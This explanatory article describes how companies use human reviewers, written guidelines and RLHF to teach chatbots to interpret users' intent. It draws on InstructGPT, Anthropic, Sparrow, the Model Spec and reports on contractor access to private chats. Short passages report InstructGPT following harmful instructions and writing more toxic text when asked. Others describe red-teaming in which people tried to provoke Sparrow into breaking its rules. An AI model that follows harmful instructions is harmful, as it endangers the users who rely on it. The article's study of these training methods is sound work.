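# How Human Reviewers Teach Chatbots to Interpret Questions

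## What human reviewers do and how a chatbot learns from them

People often ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude imprecise questions. They leave out facts, use ambiguous words, or ask for one thing when they need another. To improve the answers, companies pay human reviewers to read users' questions, work out what each user wanted, and judge, correct or rewrite the chatbot's replies. Companies then use this feedback to train the chatbot. Reviewers are also called labelers, annotators, raters or AI trainers.

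The practice is common among large developers. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations and critique the replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review, and Meta told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to improve its training data.

The work is harder than it sounds. A parent might ask, "What should I give my son for a fever?" The message does not include the boy's age, and advice that suits a ten-year-old could endanger a newborn. The question is underspecified, meaning that the right answer depends on something the user has not said. A reviewer has to notice the gap and decide how a good reply would handle it.

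### Why a language model does not answer by default

A chatbot is built on a language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. Developers call this first stage pretraining. By predicting one word after another, the model can continue any text that a user supplies. On the internet, an answer is only one of the things that may follow a question. The next line could be another question, as in an exam paper. After the fever question, it could be "He is four and has had it since Tuesday", as a post on a parents' forum might continue.

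GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, often behaved this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues showed it a few lines of code and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might produce an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

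These prompts were hand-picked (a prompt is the user's message, together with any earlier conversation that the model receives). GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, and did better when the researchers put well-chosen examples before the request, so the failure was rarely a simple lack of knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training with reviewers as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. Its reason is that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. On that account, reviewers mostly teach a model which of many plausible continuations counts as an answer, rather than teaching it medicine or programming.

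### Explicit and implicit intent

What counts as an answer depends on what the user wants. Ouyang and colleagues aimed to make a model act as the user intends, and they distinguished explicit from implicit intent. Explicit intent is the instruction itself, such as to write a story or explain code. Implicit intent is what users expect of any answer without asking, namely that it be truthful and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to Axios of intentions "stated and unstated".

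The parent's explicit intent is to learn what to give the boy, and the implicit intent is to get correct advice that won't harm him. A reply that suggests an adult dose of aspirin satisfies only the explicit intent. A reply that refuses to discuss medicine at all avoids harmful advice but doesn't tell the parent what to give him.

Sometimes a model can't follow an instruction without giving up something else the user would want, even if they didn't ask for it. Ouyang and colleagues asked their model, InstructGPT, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It listed several theories and added only at the end that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The conflict is sharper when a request is harmful. The researchers put helpfulness first during training, but told reviewers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone at the company has to decide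 which goal comes first, and that decision affects how the model responds.

The boy's missing age doesn't fit well into either half of the distinction, because it is a fact about one family, whereas truthfulness and harmlessness are expected in answers to every question. A reviewer who tries to reconstruct user intent (what the user is trying to get done, including what the words leave unsaid) therefore has to do more than check an answer for errors, using only the text. Ouyang and colleagues told their reviewers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also acknowledged that the reviewers were not the users and so could misjudge what a user meant, a weakness that no instruction removes. For example, a reviewer who pictures a schoolboy with a temperature will mark the same reply differently from one who pictures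 a baby.

### The forms that feedback takes

Reviewers can record a judgement in several ways, and users supply one more. Applied to the fever question, they look like this:

| Form of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Writing an answer | A reviewer writes a reply that asks the boy's age and lists the signs that call for a doctor. |
| Correcting an answer | A reviewer deletes aspirin, which doctors advise against for children, from the chatbot's draft. |
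| Comparing two answers | A reviewer prefers the reply that asks the boy's age to the one that assumes he is an adult. |
| Rating one answer on a scale | A reviewer gives 4 out of 7 to an accurate reply that leaves the warning about babies to the last line. |
| Scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria with points | A reviewer awards five points for asking the age and three for the warning signs. |
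| A user's thumbs-up | The parent clicks the thumbs-up button under the reply. |

An answer that a reviewer has written or corrected is a demonstration, which the model learns to imitate. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, since every word shows what a good reply looks like, but they take the most work to produce. Writing and correcting can overlap. When OpenAI (2022) had trainers compose example conversations for ChatGPT, it gave them suggestions written by a model.

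A preference comparison, in which a reviewer chooses one answer over another, is easier for the reviewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that in some domains people could compare two examples more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Comparison also suits tasks in which people can recognise good performance but cannot produce it. For example, anyone can see which of two attempts by a simulated robot looks more like a backflip, even though nobody could easily steer its joints through one. Comparison suits medical questions less well, because a layperson can tell which of two replies is clearer but may not know which has the right dose.

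Comparisons have limits too. If both replies to the parent are dangerous, the reviewer's choice records only which was less bad, while a rating or a rubric score can mark both as failures. Companies mix the forms for reasons like this. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the project's contractors summarise what the user was trying to do, then critique several replies and rate them from one to seven.

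Unlike the other kinds of feedback, a thumbs-up comes from the user. The parent knows exactly what the question meant, while a reviewer can only infer it. But a worried parent at midnight is poorly placed to check the advice, and may click as much out of relief as because the advice is good.

### From a judgement to a change in behaviour

Training on this feedback changes the chatbot's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine which words it produces. It does not give the chatbot rules to look up. The method that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022 trains the model first on demonstrations, then on comparisons.

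To learn from demonstrations, the model continues its word-prediction training on prompts paired with answers written by reviewers. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Training on each pair slightly adjusts the parameters to make the reviewer's answer a more probable continuation of the prompt. After enough examples, the model responds to a question with an answer like the reviewers' instead of more questions.

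Training a model to imitate reviewers' answers has drawbacks, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. A wrong dose and "high temperature" in place of "fever" both count as departures from the reviewer's text. The model also learns to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones.

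Comparisons address this by showing which differences people care about. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a reviewer picks the better one or ranks them all. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give higher numbers to the answers reviewers preferred. It can then score answers that no person has read, which matters because the next stage needs far more judgements than people could supply.

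That stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and score. The chatbot's model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Developers add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point, partly so that its outputs don't become too different from those the reward model learned from, as Stiennon and colleagues explained. Reviewers can then compare answers from the improved model, and the developer can train again. Learning from a reward based on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

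If reviewers regularly prefer replies that ask for a missing age, the reward model will tend to score such replies higher, perhaps even on questions about coughs and rashes that no reviewer saw. Reinforcement learning will then make the chatbot more likely to ask. If reviewers instead prefer a quick and confident recommendation, the same procedure will train the chatbot to guess. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the reviewers understood the parent correctly or knew the right dose. OpenAI listed this among ChatGPT's limitations at its launch, writing that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their reviewers and themselves, and they claimed no broader match with human values.

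The method began with systems that learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained these systems by having people choose between pairs of clips one to two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and reviewers preferred the results to the summaries the posts' writers had supplied. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed, and reviewers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT followed later that year and used the same methods. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, including both the user's and the assistant's parts.

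### Training, testing and safety review

A person who reads a chatbot conversation for a company may be doing any of several jobs, which public discussion tends to confuse. The reviewer's task can look identical whether the company is training the model or testing it. A score of six out of seven, for example, may be used to change the model in the next round of training or only to measure how well it performs.

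Training and testing differ in how the developer uses reviewers' scores, and careful developers keep the material for each separate. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed none of the prompts in the training data. They also hired a second group of reviewers who had produced none of that data. Without these precautions, a model could score well because it had been trained on similar prompts from the same customers, or because its training reflected the tastes of the people scoring it. Developers don't use these test scores to adjust the model's parameters, although a company may well consult them when deciding which version to release. User feedback can serve a similar purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report bad answers so that it could learn about faults it had not yet found, which is different from training the model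 on every click.

In a safety review, a person reads a conversation that has raised a concern, for example that a user has broken the rules or may be about to hurt someone, and decides whether the concern is justified. The reviewer is not judging how well the chatbot interpreted the question. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes the rating work in Project Lily as separate from these reviews.

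Users' confusion is somewhat understandable. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI's website discusses human review mainly in connection with violations and safety concerns, and that the company pointed to a separate page only after Cox's article appeared. That page says people may review content to "improve model performance". The parent with the feverish son broke no rule and gave no cause for alarm, but a reviewer may still read the question because the setting that makes conversations eligible for this kind of review is on by default for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

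## Writing the instructions that reviewers judge by

A reviewer judging replies to the fever question has to decide whether asking the boy's age is better than naming a medicine straight away, and whether a warning about babies makes a reply better or just longer. Companies try to settle such points in advance with guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a good answer. The reward model can carry a choice made in the guidelines over to answers to questions that no reviewer reads.

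The person writing the instructions has to decide how far a reviewer may read beyond a short prompt, and when a prompt is too unclear to judge at all. They have to define words such as "helpful", "truthful" and "appropriate", or each reviewer will use their own definitions. They also have to rank these qualities so that reviewers can judge a reply that is helpful but wrong, or accurate but useless.

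Skipping unclear prompts only partly solves the problem of ambiguity. The reviewers for Ouyang and colleagues skipped only the very unclear ones. They still judged answers to prompts they had marked as ambiguous, which made up about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

### InstructGPT's instructions

The 2022 guidelines for InstructGPT are dated, but they remain an unusually full public example of instructions for reviewers. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered reviewers' questions in a shared chat room, and rewrote passages that were confusing or inconsistent. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's public repository, links to two of the resulting documents, one for the final evaluation on customers' prompts and one for a separate test for toxic language.

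Reviewers in the final evaluation first had to work out what the task was. A customer might give an instruction outright, or might paste in several film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one. In the second case, the reviewer should assume that the customer wanted the last one classified. Someone who typed the opening line of a story about a frog presumably wanted the rest of it.

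Ouyang and colleagues told reviewers that a helpful answer follows the user's intention. It should address the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. It should not assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the American one. It should not ramble or invent circumstances. For example, a polite reply to an email should not say that the user is busy but free next weekend. But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the answer may make up whatever it needs.

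Under these rules, a reply that assumes, without saying so, that the feverish boy is ten adds something the parent did not supply. But the advice on asking questions back applied to instructions that were "too confusing", and the parent's message isn't confusing; it just leaves out the boy's age. A reviewer would have had to read the advice loosely to apply it here.

Truthfulness meant giving accurate information and not misleading the user, which included correcting false assumptions in the question. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, answering that the reasons were unclear would be untruthful, because she never went to jail. Harmlessness meant not causing physical, psychological or social harm to people, not damaging property or the environment, and not giving bad real-world advice.

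The researchers told reviewers that when these aims conflicted, they should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. The fever question is medical, so this exception does not apply. Reviewers should rank a safer reply above one that gives a convenient dose with a slight risk of error, however much more useful the parent might find the riskier reply. For borderline cases, reviewers could ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

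That order of priority applied only to the test. In training, helpfulness came first. The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out how. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent questions.

Probably because training put helpfulness first, the InstructGPT models usually followed the user's instructions even when this could cause real harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The published evaluation instructions reverse the training priorities, so they do not describe how the models were trained.

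Another of the model's habits, hedging, may have come directly from the guidelines. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers suspected that the hedging arose partly because they had told reviewers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Reviewers may then have favoured cautious answers in general, and the reward model learned this preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it shows how a sensible instruction can go wrong once training applies it to every question.

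Early in the project, reviewers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The finished instructions still had mistakes. Those for toxicity gave a scale from 0 to 2 for both toxicity and continuity (how plausibly the output continues the preceding text), but then defined continuity scores of 1, 4 and 7.

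When guidelines are revised partway through a project, labels made before and after the change may follow different rules. *Writing great instructions*, from Mercor, a company that recruits people for this kind of work, recommends numbering each version and recording which one applied to each task. Without that record, a developer who finds that two reviewers disagree may blame one of them for following the guidelines in force at the time.

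### Open preference and separate rules

Other developers in the same period wrote far shorter instructions or divided the work differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In some conversations workers sought help and picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Collecting the two kinds of judgement separately meant workers did not have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. The researchers had to settle that balance later, when they mixed the two sets of data for training.

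*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) was almost as open. Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher, drew partly on the InstructGPT document but replaced its definition of helpfulness with "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Reviewers marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 8. The scale has no midpoint, so a reviewer who saw a tie still had to lean one way by choosing 4 or 5. Reviewers who did not know the subject could do some light research or skip the task. Lambert listed only a few faults, which were easy to spot, such as a reply that promises to do what the user asked and then stops without doing it.

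For the fever question, this design records which reply the reviewer would like to receive. A parent of small children may choose the one that asks the boy's age, and a student who wants a quick answer may choose the one that names a medicine. Both have followed the instructions. With enough reviewers, the data will reflect a range of tastes that no single author would have thought to write down, but it will also include the choices of people who don't know that a baby's fever can be serious.

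In the Anthropic data, the crowdworkers also wrote the user's side of the conversation, so they knew what they had meant. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for companies commissioning such work, similarly has reviewers write a prompt in their own field and then rank the replies. Reviewers then don't have to guess the intent, but the questions come from people who are paid to think of them. Mercor's template also ranks helpfulness above accuracy and harmlessness, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's training data, and has reviewers explain any trade-off they made. Its definition of accuracy includes giving all the relevant information, so a correct reply to the parent that left out the warning signs would lose marks for accuracy. The published InstructGPT definition of truthfulness requires only that a reply be accurate and not misleading.

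DeepMind took the opposite course with Sparrow, a research chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) breaks good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats or pretending to be human. Participants tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, and reviewers judged whether it had. The researchers also collected ordinary preference comparisons, so the rules limited the choice of reply, but people still judged which reply was better.

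A reviewer who checks one rule at a time needs less judgement than one who weighs everything at once, and the answer shows the developer which rule was broken. After Sparrow was trained, participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. But that figure covers only the faults that someone had written a rule against, and it doesn't measure whether the rules were good. For example, Sparrow was not supposed to offer medical advice, though it could suggest seeing a professional. A reply that followed this rule might well be safe but not much help to the parent at midnight.

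### Who sets the standard now

Large developers now publish long documents on how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it contains some hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults, which are best guesses for when nobody has stated a preference. Short examples show a good reply beside a bad one, usually for a borderline prompt. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version.

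OpenAI also explains why it writes detailed guidance instead of telling a capable model to "be helpful and safe". A model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent across similar prompts. Where people disagree about values, intelligence alone can't determine which trade-off to make, but a written rule at least lets outsiders dispute the choice.

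Inferring what a user wants has become more prominent in successive versions. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) listed misunderstanding the task among the main risks, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. OpenAI wanted the model to notice which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In August 2026 the company clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, the problem behind the Clinton example in the InstructGPT guidelines. On 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". The same revision removed most of the detailed style guidance.

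Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the aim behind it and the unstated standards the user would expect. This largely overlaps with the explicit and implicit intent that guided the work on InstructGPT.

How these documents reach paid reviewers is much less clear. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for human readers, including its own employees, and that it also uses the document in training and evaluation. OpenAI deliberately left out the training recipe. It could turn a passage into guidelines for contractors, instructions for a model that scores answers, or a set of test questions, and the public text would look the same in each case. Press accounts of Project Lily, including its targets for style, give a partial view of the working instructions.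 The InstructGPT documents give more detail than the Model Spec on how a reviewer should judge two imperfect answers.

Anthropic wrote its constitution chiefly for Claude. It doesn't include instructions for how the company's human reviewers should score a reply. Anthropic has explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies, so the constitution can shape the model without a person comparing those replies.

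OpenAI has tried to let outsiders influence its standard. In early pilot studies, it asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour and proposed rules. It used some of their feedback but admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In August 2025 it reported a larger exercise, called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI found that their choices largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 revision drew on this input to clarify sections on safety limits and truth-seeking.

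The survey offers some evidence that the Model Spec is not far from public opinion, at least on the questions OpenAI chose to ask. A thousand people is a respectable sample for a survey but a small number compared with ChatGPT's users, and broad agreement can hide a minority with strong objections. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on, and it consulted participants only on a standard it had already drafted.

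### What happens when groups write their own rules

The document will not cover every case, however long it is. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings to settle cases its drafters did not foresee. Reviewers and their managers make similar rulings whenever they discuss a difficult example. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when separate groups make these rulings without consulting each other. The title refers to legal systems that develop through precedent and so come to differ between countries.

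The researchers formed six groups of two among themselves. Every group started from the same one-sentence definitions and scored chatbot replies in short conversations on a five-point scale for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Members each scored 50 replies alone, then discussed their differences in a half-hour recorded video call. Groups 1 and 2 had to rescore the same replies, in a different order, until their members agreed closely enough to move on to new ones. The target was an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The other four groups moved on to new replies whether their members agreed or not. Finally, each group wrote guidelines, which the researchers gave to crowdworkers.

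Of the six groups, only Groups 1 and 2 reached the target, which suggests that discussing the same cases more than once helped the pairs settle on shared rules. It may also have helped them remember their decisions about those particular replies, since agreement in both groups fell when they first moved to new replies.

The members of a group agreed with each other more than with members of other groups, and the recordings show why. All six treated appropriateness in much the same way, as a matter of whether the reply made sense and was relevant to the conversation. They interpreted the other two categories quite differently:

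| Groups | What they counted as information content | What they counted as humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How specific the information was | Whether a person would have said it, appropriate or not |
| 2 | How many sentences the reply had and whether it was correct | Whether a person could have said it, with attention to grammar |
| 3 and 6 | How much new information the reply contained, read alone | The reply read alone, so a copy of an earlier line could score well |
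| 4 and 5 | The information in the reply, read with the conversation | The reply read in context, so repetition lowered the score |

Suppose a chatbot answered the parent with only "How old is he?" Groups 3 and 6 would mark this low for information content because it gives no new information. Groups 4 and 5 gave at least three out of five to replies that were relevant but added nothing new. All four groups started from the same definition, and none of them made a mistake. But a model trained on scores from Groups 3 and 6 would learn that asking is a poor answer, while one trained on scores from Groups 4 and 5 would be penalised less for asking.

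The written guidelines conveyed only part of what the groups had worked out. Lee and colleagues chose crowdworkers who had agreed closely with the researchers in a trial, but agreement dropped sharply on the main task. Among workers using guidelines from Groups 3 to 6, kappa for information content averaged 0.31 between those with the same guidelines and 0.22 between those with different ones. For appropriateness, the averages were 0.42 and 0.38, so sharing guidelines made little difference. The original pairs had probably discussed much of their shared understanding without writing it down.

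The study was small. Its participants were its own authors, the conversations were in English, and it tested only three categories. Workers who shared a set of guidelines generally agreed more, and the study does not show that detailed guidelines are bad. But it does show that a team can reach high agreement by adopting a convention that another careful team would reject. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against treating agreement as proof that the scores measure what they should.

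The main argument against long rulebooks is that they make reviewers more consistent partly by replacing the reviewers' views with those of whoever wrote the rules. Ouyang and colleagues said they had influenced InstructGPT in this way, because they wrote the instructions and ruled on the difficult cases. Letting reviewers choose the reply they prefer brings in more points of view, though only those of the people a company hires, and it makes disagreement hard to interpret. If two reviewers choose different replies to the parent, they may want different things from a chatbot, or one of them may not know that the dose depends on age.

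Whether to set a strict rule or leave room for reviewers' judgement depends on what is being judged. A rule that advice on children's medicine must take age into account rests on facts that the rule's author can check, and a reviewer's personal taste adds nothing to it. But reasonable parents differ on whether a reply should open with a word of sympathy, and a strict rule there would mostly reproduce the author's idea of good manners in millions of conversations. OpenAI's decision to drop most of its style guidance fits this distinction, although the company may simply have found that newer models no longer needed it. There is still little evidence on how much the wording of instructions matters. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect reviewers' judgements and, through them, the model.

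## Choosing the questions and the reviewers

Guidelines tell reviewers how to judge a reply, but a company also has to choose the reviewers and the questions they see. A chatbot is unlikely to learn to ask a child's age if questions like the fever question rarely come up in training, or if the reviewers don't know that age matters.

Prompts come mainly from reviewers, who write them, and from users' conversations. OpenAI uses both. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" as one of the company's three main sources of information, alongside the public internet and data from partners.

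### Written prompts and real ones

Ouyang and colleagues began with written prompts because they had little choice. They wanted examples of people giving a model instructions, and customers seldom typed instructions to GPT-3. The researchers therefore asked their reviewers to write three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain prompts** could be any task the reviewer thought of, as long as the tasks were varied.
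- **Few-shot prompts** combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets already marked positive or negative.
- **User-based prompts** followed the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. Another reviewer first rewrote the applications as vague tasks, so that nothing in them pointed to a particular applicant.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on these prompts and released a test version in early 2021. Customers could give this model instructions, and their prompts supplied much of the later data. Prompts written by reviewers still made up 89% of the training prompts for demonstrations, but only 20% of those for comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts. The 89% figure overstates how many tasks the reviewers invented, because the researchers turned one instruction into several training examples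 by pairing it with different worked examples.

In the demonstration data, the median written prompt was 324 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while the median customer prompt was 67. The worked examples probably explain much of that gap. Customers' open questions, the kind a model answers from general knowledge, were shorter still. Half of them had 18 tokens or fewer, and the parent's question has about ten.

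Paid writers can aim prompts at a weakness the company wants to fix. But when they invent a question about a sick child, they may not think to leave out the child's age, as a real parent might. Prompts from real users contain such omissions, but they cover only what current users ask.

In the InstructGPT comparison data, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Requests for advice made up only 3.9% of the prompts in the test set, so a reviewer would have read far more stories and advertisements than answers to questions about, say, a child's fever.

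Some evidence suggests that the choice of questions affects the model. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, and compared them with a model trained on the InstructGPT demonstrations. Reviewers preferred the FLAN model's answers about 30% of the time and the T0 model's about 27%. All three models had learned by imitating example answers, and the researchers concluded that the public collections weren't varied enough. Such collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, like classification, which customers rarely wanted. The test gave the InstructGPT data an advantage, since the test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers.

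False premises are a smaller example. InstructGPT sometimes accepted them, as it did with the question about eating socks, and the researchers suspected that few training prompts contained any. If they were right, even reviewers with perfect guidelines had little chance to teach the model to correct such questions. The researchers thought deliberately collecting prompts that expose the fault would greatly reduce it.

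They also removed near-duplicates from the customers' prompts by looking for prompts with the same long opening, and limited each customer to about 200 prompts so that a few heavy users would not dominate. In the main text of their paper, the limit applies to each user account, but in the appendix it applies to each organisation. A firm with ten accounts could contribute about 2,000 prompts under the first rule and about 200 under the second. They kept the test customers separate from the training customers.

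Finally, they dropped any training prompt that contained personal information. This protects customers but removes the whole request along with the personal details. People who want help with a CV or a difficult letter are more likely to include such details than people who want a poem, so the model was probably trained on fewer of their requests.

All the customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The researchers left out prompts from products that customers had built, because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model there, they saw an alert that OpenAI might train on their prompts.

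### What reviewers can see of a real conversation

With ChatGPT, consent depends on a setting that is on by default. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. In some Project Lily conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret.

OpenAI says on its consumer data help page that authorised staff and outside service providers may read users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It limits access to people who need it, requires them to complete privacy training first and logs every access. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

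Project Lily's reviewers don't see usernames. OpenAI also runs each conversation through Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details. The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. If the parent had signed the message and added a phone number, the reviewer should see only labels in place of the name and number.

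OpenAI released a version of the filter for public use in April 2026. In the model card, a technical description published with it, OpenAI (2026) reports that the filter found 98% of the personal information in a standard set of artificial texts. It did much worse when the surrounding words contained fewer clues. It caught 92% of phone numbers introduced by a phrase such as "This is my home landline number", but 32% of those that stood alone. It found only 41% of addresses, even when they were introduced this way. The share of personal details it found also varied by language, from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa.

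Medical and legal questions were another weak point. On an artificial set of them, the released version found about 80% of the details it should have masked. It also masked many details that the test's designers hadn't marked as personal, partly because they had counted only details about the person asking. After further training on a tenth of the available examples, the filter found 96% and made few mistaken masks, which shows why the type of text used in training matters. OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally, so these figures don't measure how much personal information reaches Project Lily's reviewers.

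OpenAI says the filter is "not an anonymization tool". It can miss unusual identifiers, and it makes more mistakes in short texts, such as many chatbot conversations. It also leaves much of the context in place by design. A reviewer who didn't know that the boy had a fever could not judge the reply. But a conversation can identify someone without any of the eight kinds of detail, for example if the parent mentions being the only vet on a small island.

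Masking too much can mislead reviewers. A parent might give the boy's date of birth instead of his age. The filter treats a date of birth as personal and should mask it, so the reviewer would see a question with no age in it. If a reply correctly used the boy's age, the age would appear made up, and the reviewer might prefer a reply that asked for information the parent had already given. OpenAI has not reported how often this happens, though it warns in its model card that excessive masking can remove context that reviewers need.

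Reviewers may also get context from outside the conversation. According to Cox, each conversation comes with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier use of ChatGPT that can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. Tom's Hardware adds that the summary covers the user's questions and interests. This could be very useful for judging intent. If the summary mentions a newborn, the reviewer can see that a reply with doses for a schoolboy has missed the point. But the summary also makes the privacy problem worse, because it shows details from many conversations to a stranger who would otherwise have read only one. A town, a job and a child's illness may each be harmless alone but could identify a family when combined.

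### What the training settings control

A ChatGPT user can opt out of training in the Data Controls menu, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that this applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, including everything typed before that reply.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats unless the user saves them, although it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. It removes deleted ordinary chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. A deleted chat may therefore remain in a dataset, as Tom's Hardware points out.

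Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review to improve Claude only for people who have opted in through a setting called "Help improve our AI models". The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of Cox's article, adds that Anthropic first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. Tom's Hardware claims that the equivalent setting is on by default in every chatbot its writer could think of. That doesn't match Anthropic's description, so checking the setting is safer for Claude users than relying on either account. Google states in the Privacy Hub for its Gemini chatbot that "humans may review some saved chats". Cox found Google more direct about the practice than OpenAI.

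These settings also affect which questions reviewers see. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare accounts, so a parent's question about children's doses may be included when a nurse's question through a hospital account is not. People with something sensitive to ask are probably the most likely to opt out or use a temporary chat. If so, reviewers see fewer of the conversations in which a misunderstanding would do the most harm. A company can't easily fix this without overriding users' choices or going back to prompts written by reviewers.

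### What Meta's contractors reported

In August 2025, four contract workers who had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that people talked to it as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and sometimes sent it explicit photos (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). The workers had found the job through Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, and a similar platform called Alignerr.

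*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that one worker saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Two workers had seen selfies sent by users in the United States and India. Contractors also saw names, phone numbers, email addresses and hobbies. Users had typed some of these details themselves, and Meta had placed others beside the conversation. Workers who had done similar jobs for other technology companies said that Meta's projects were more likely to include personal data.

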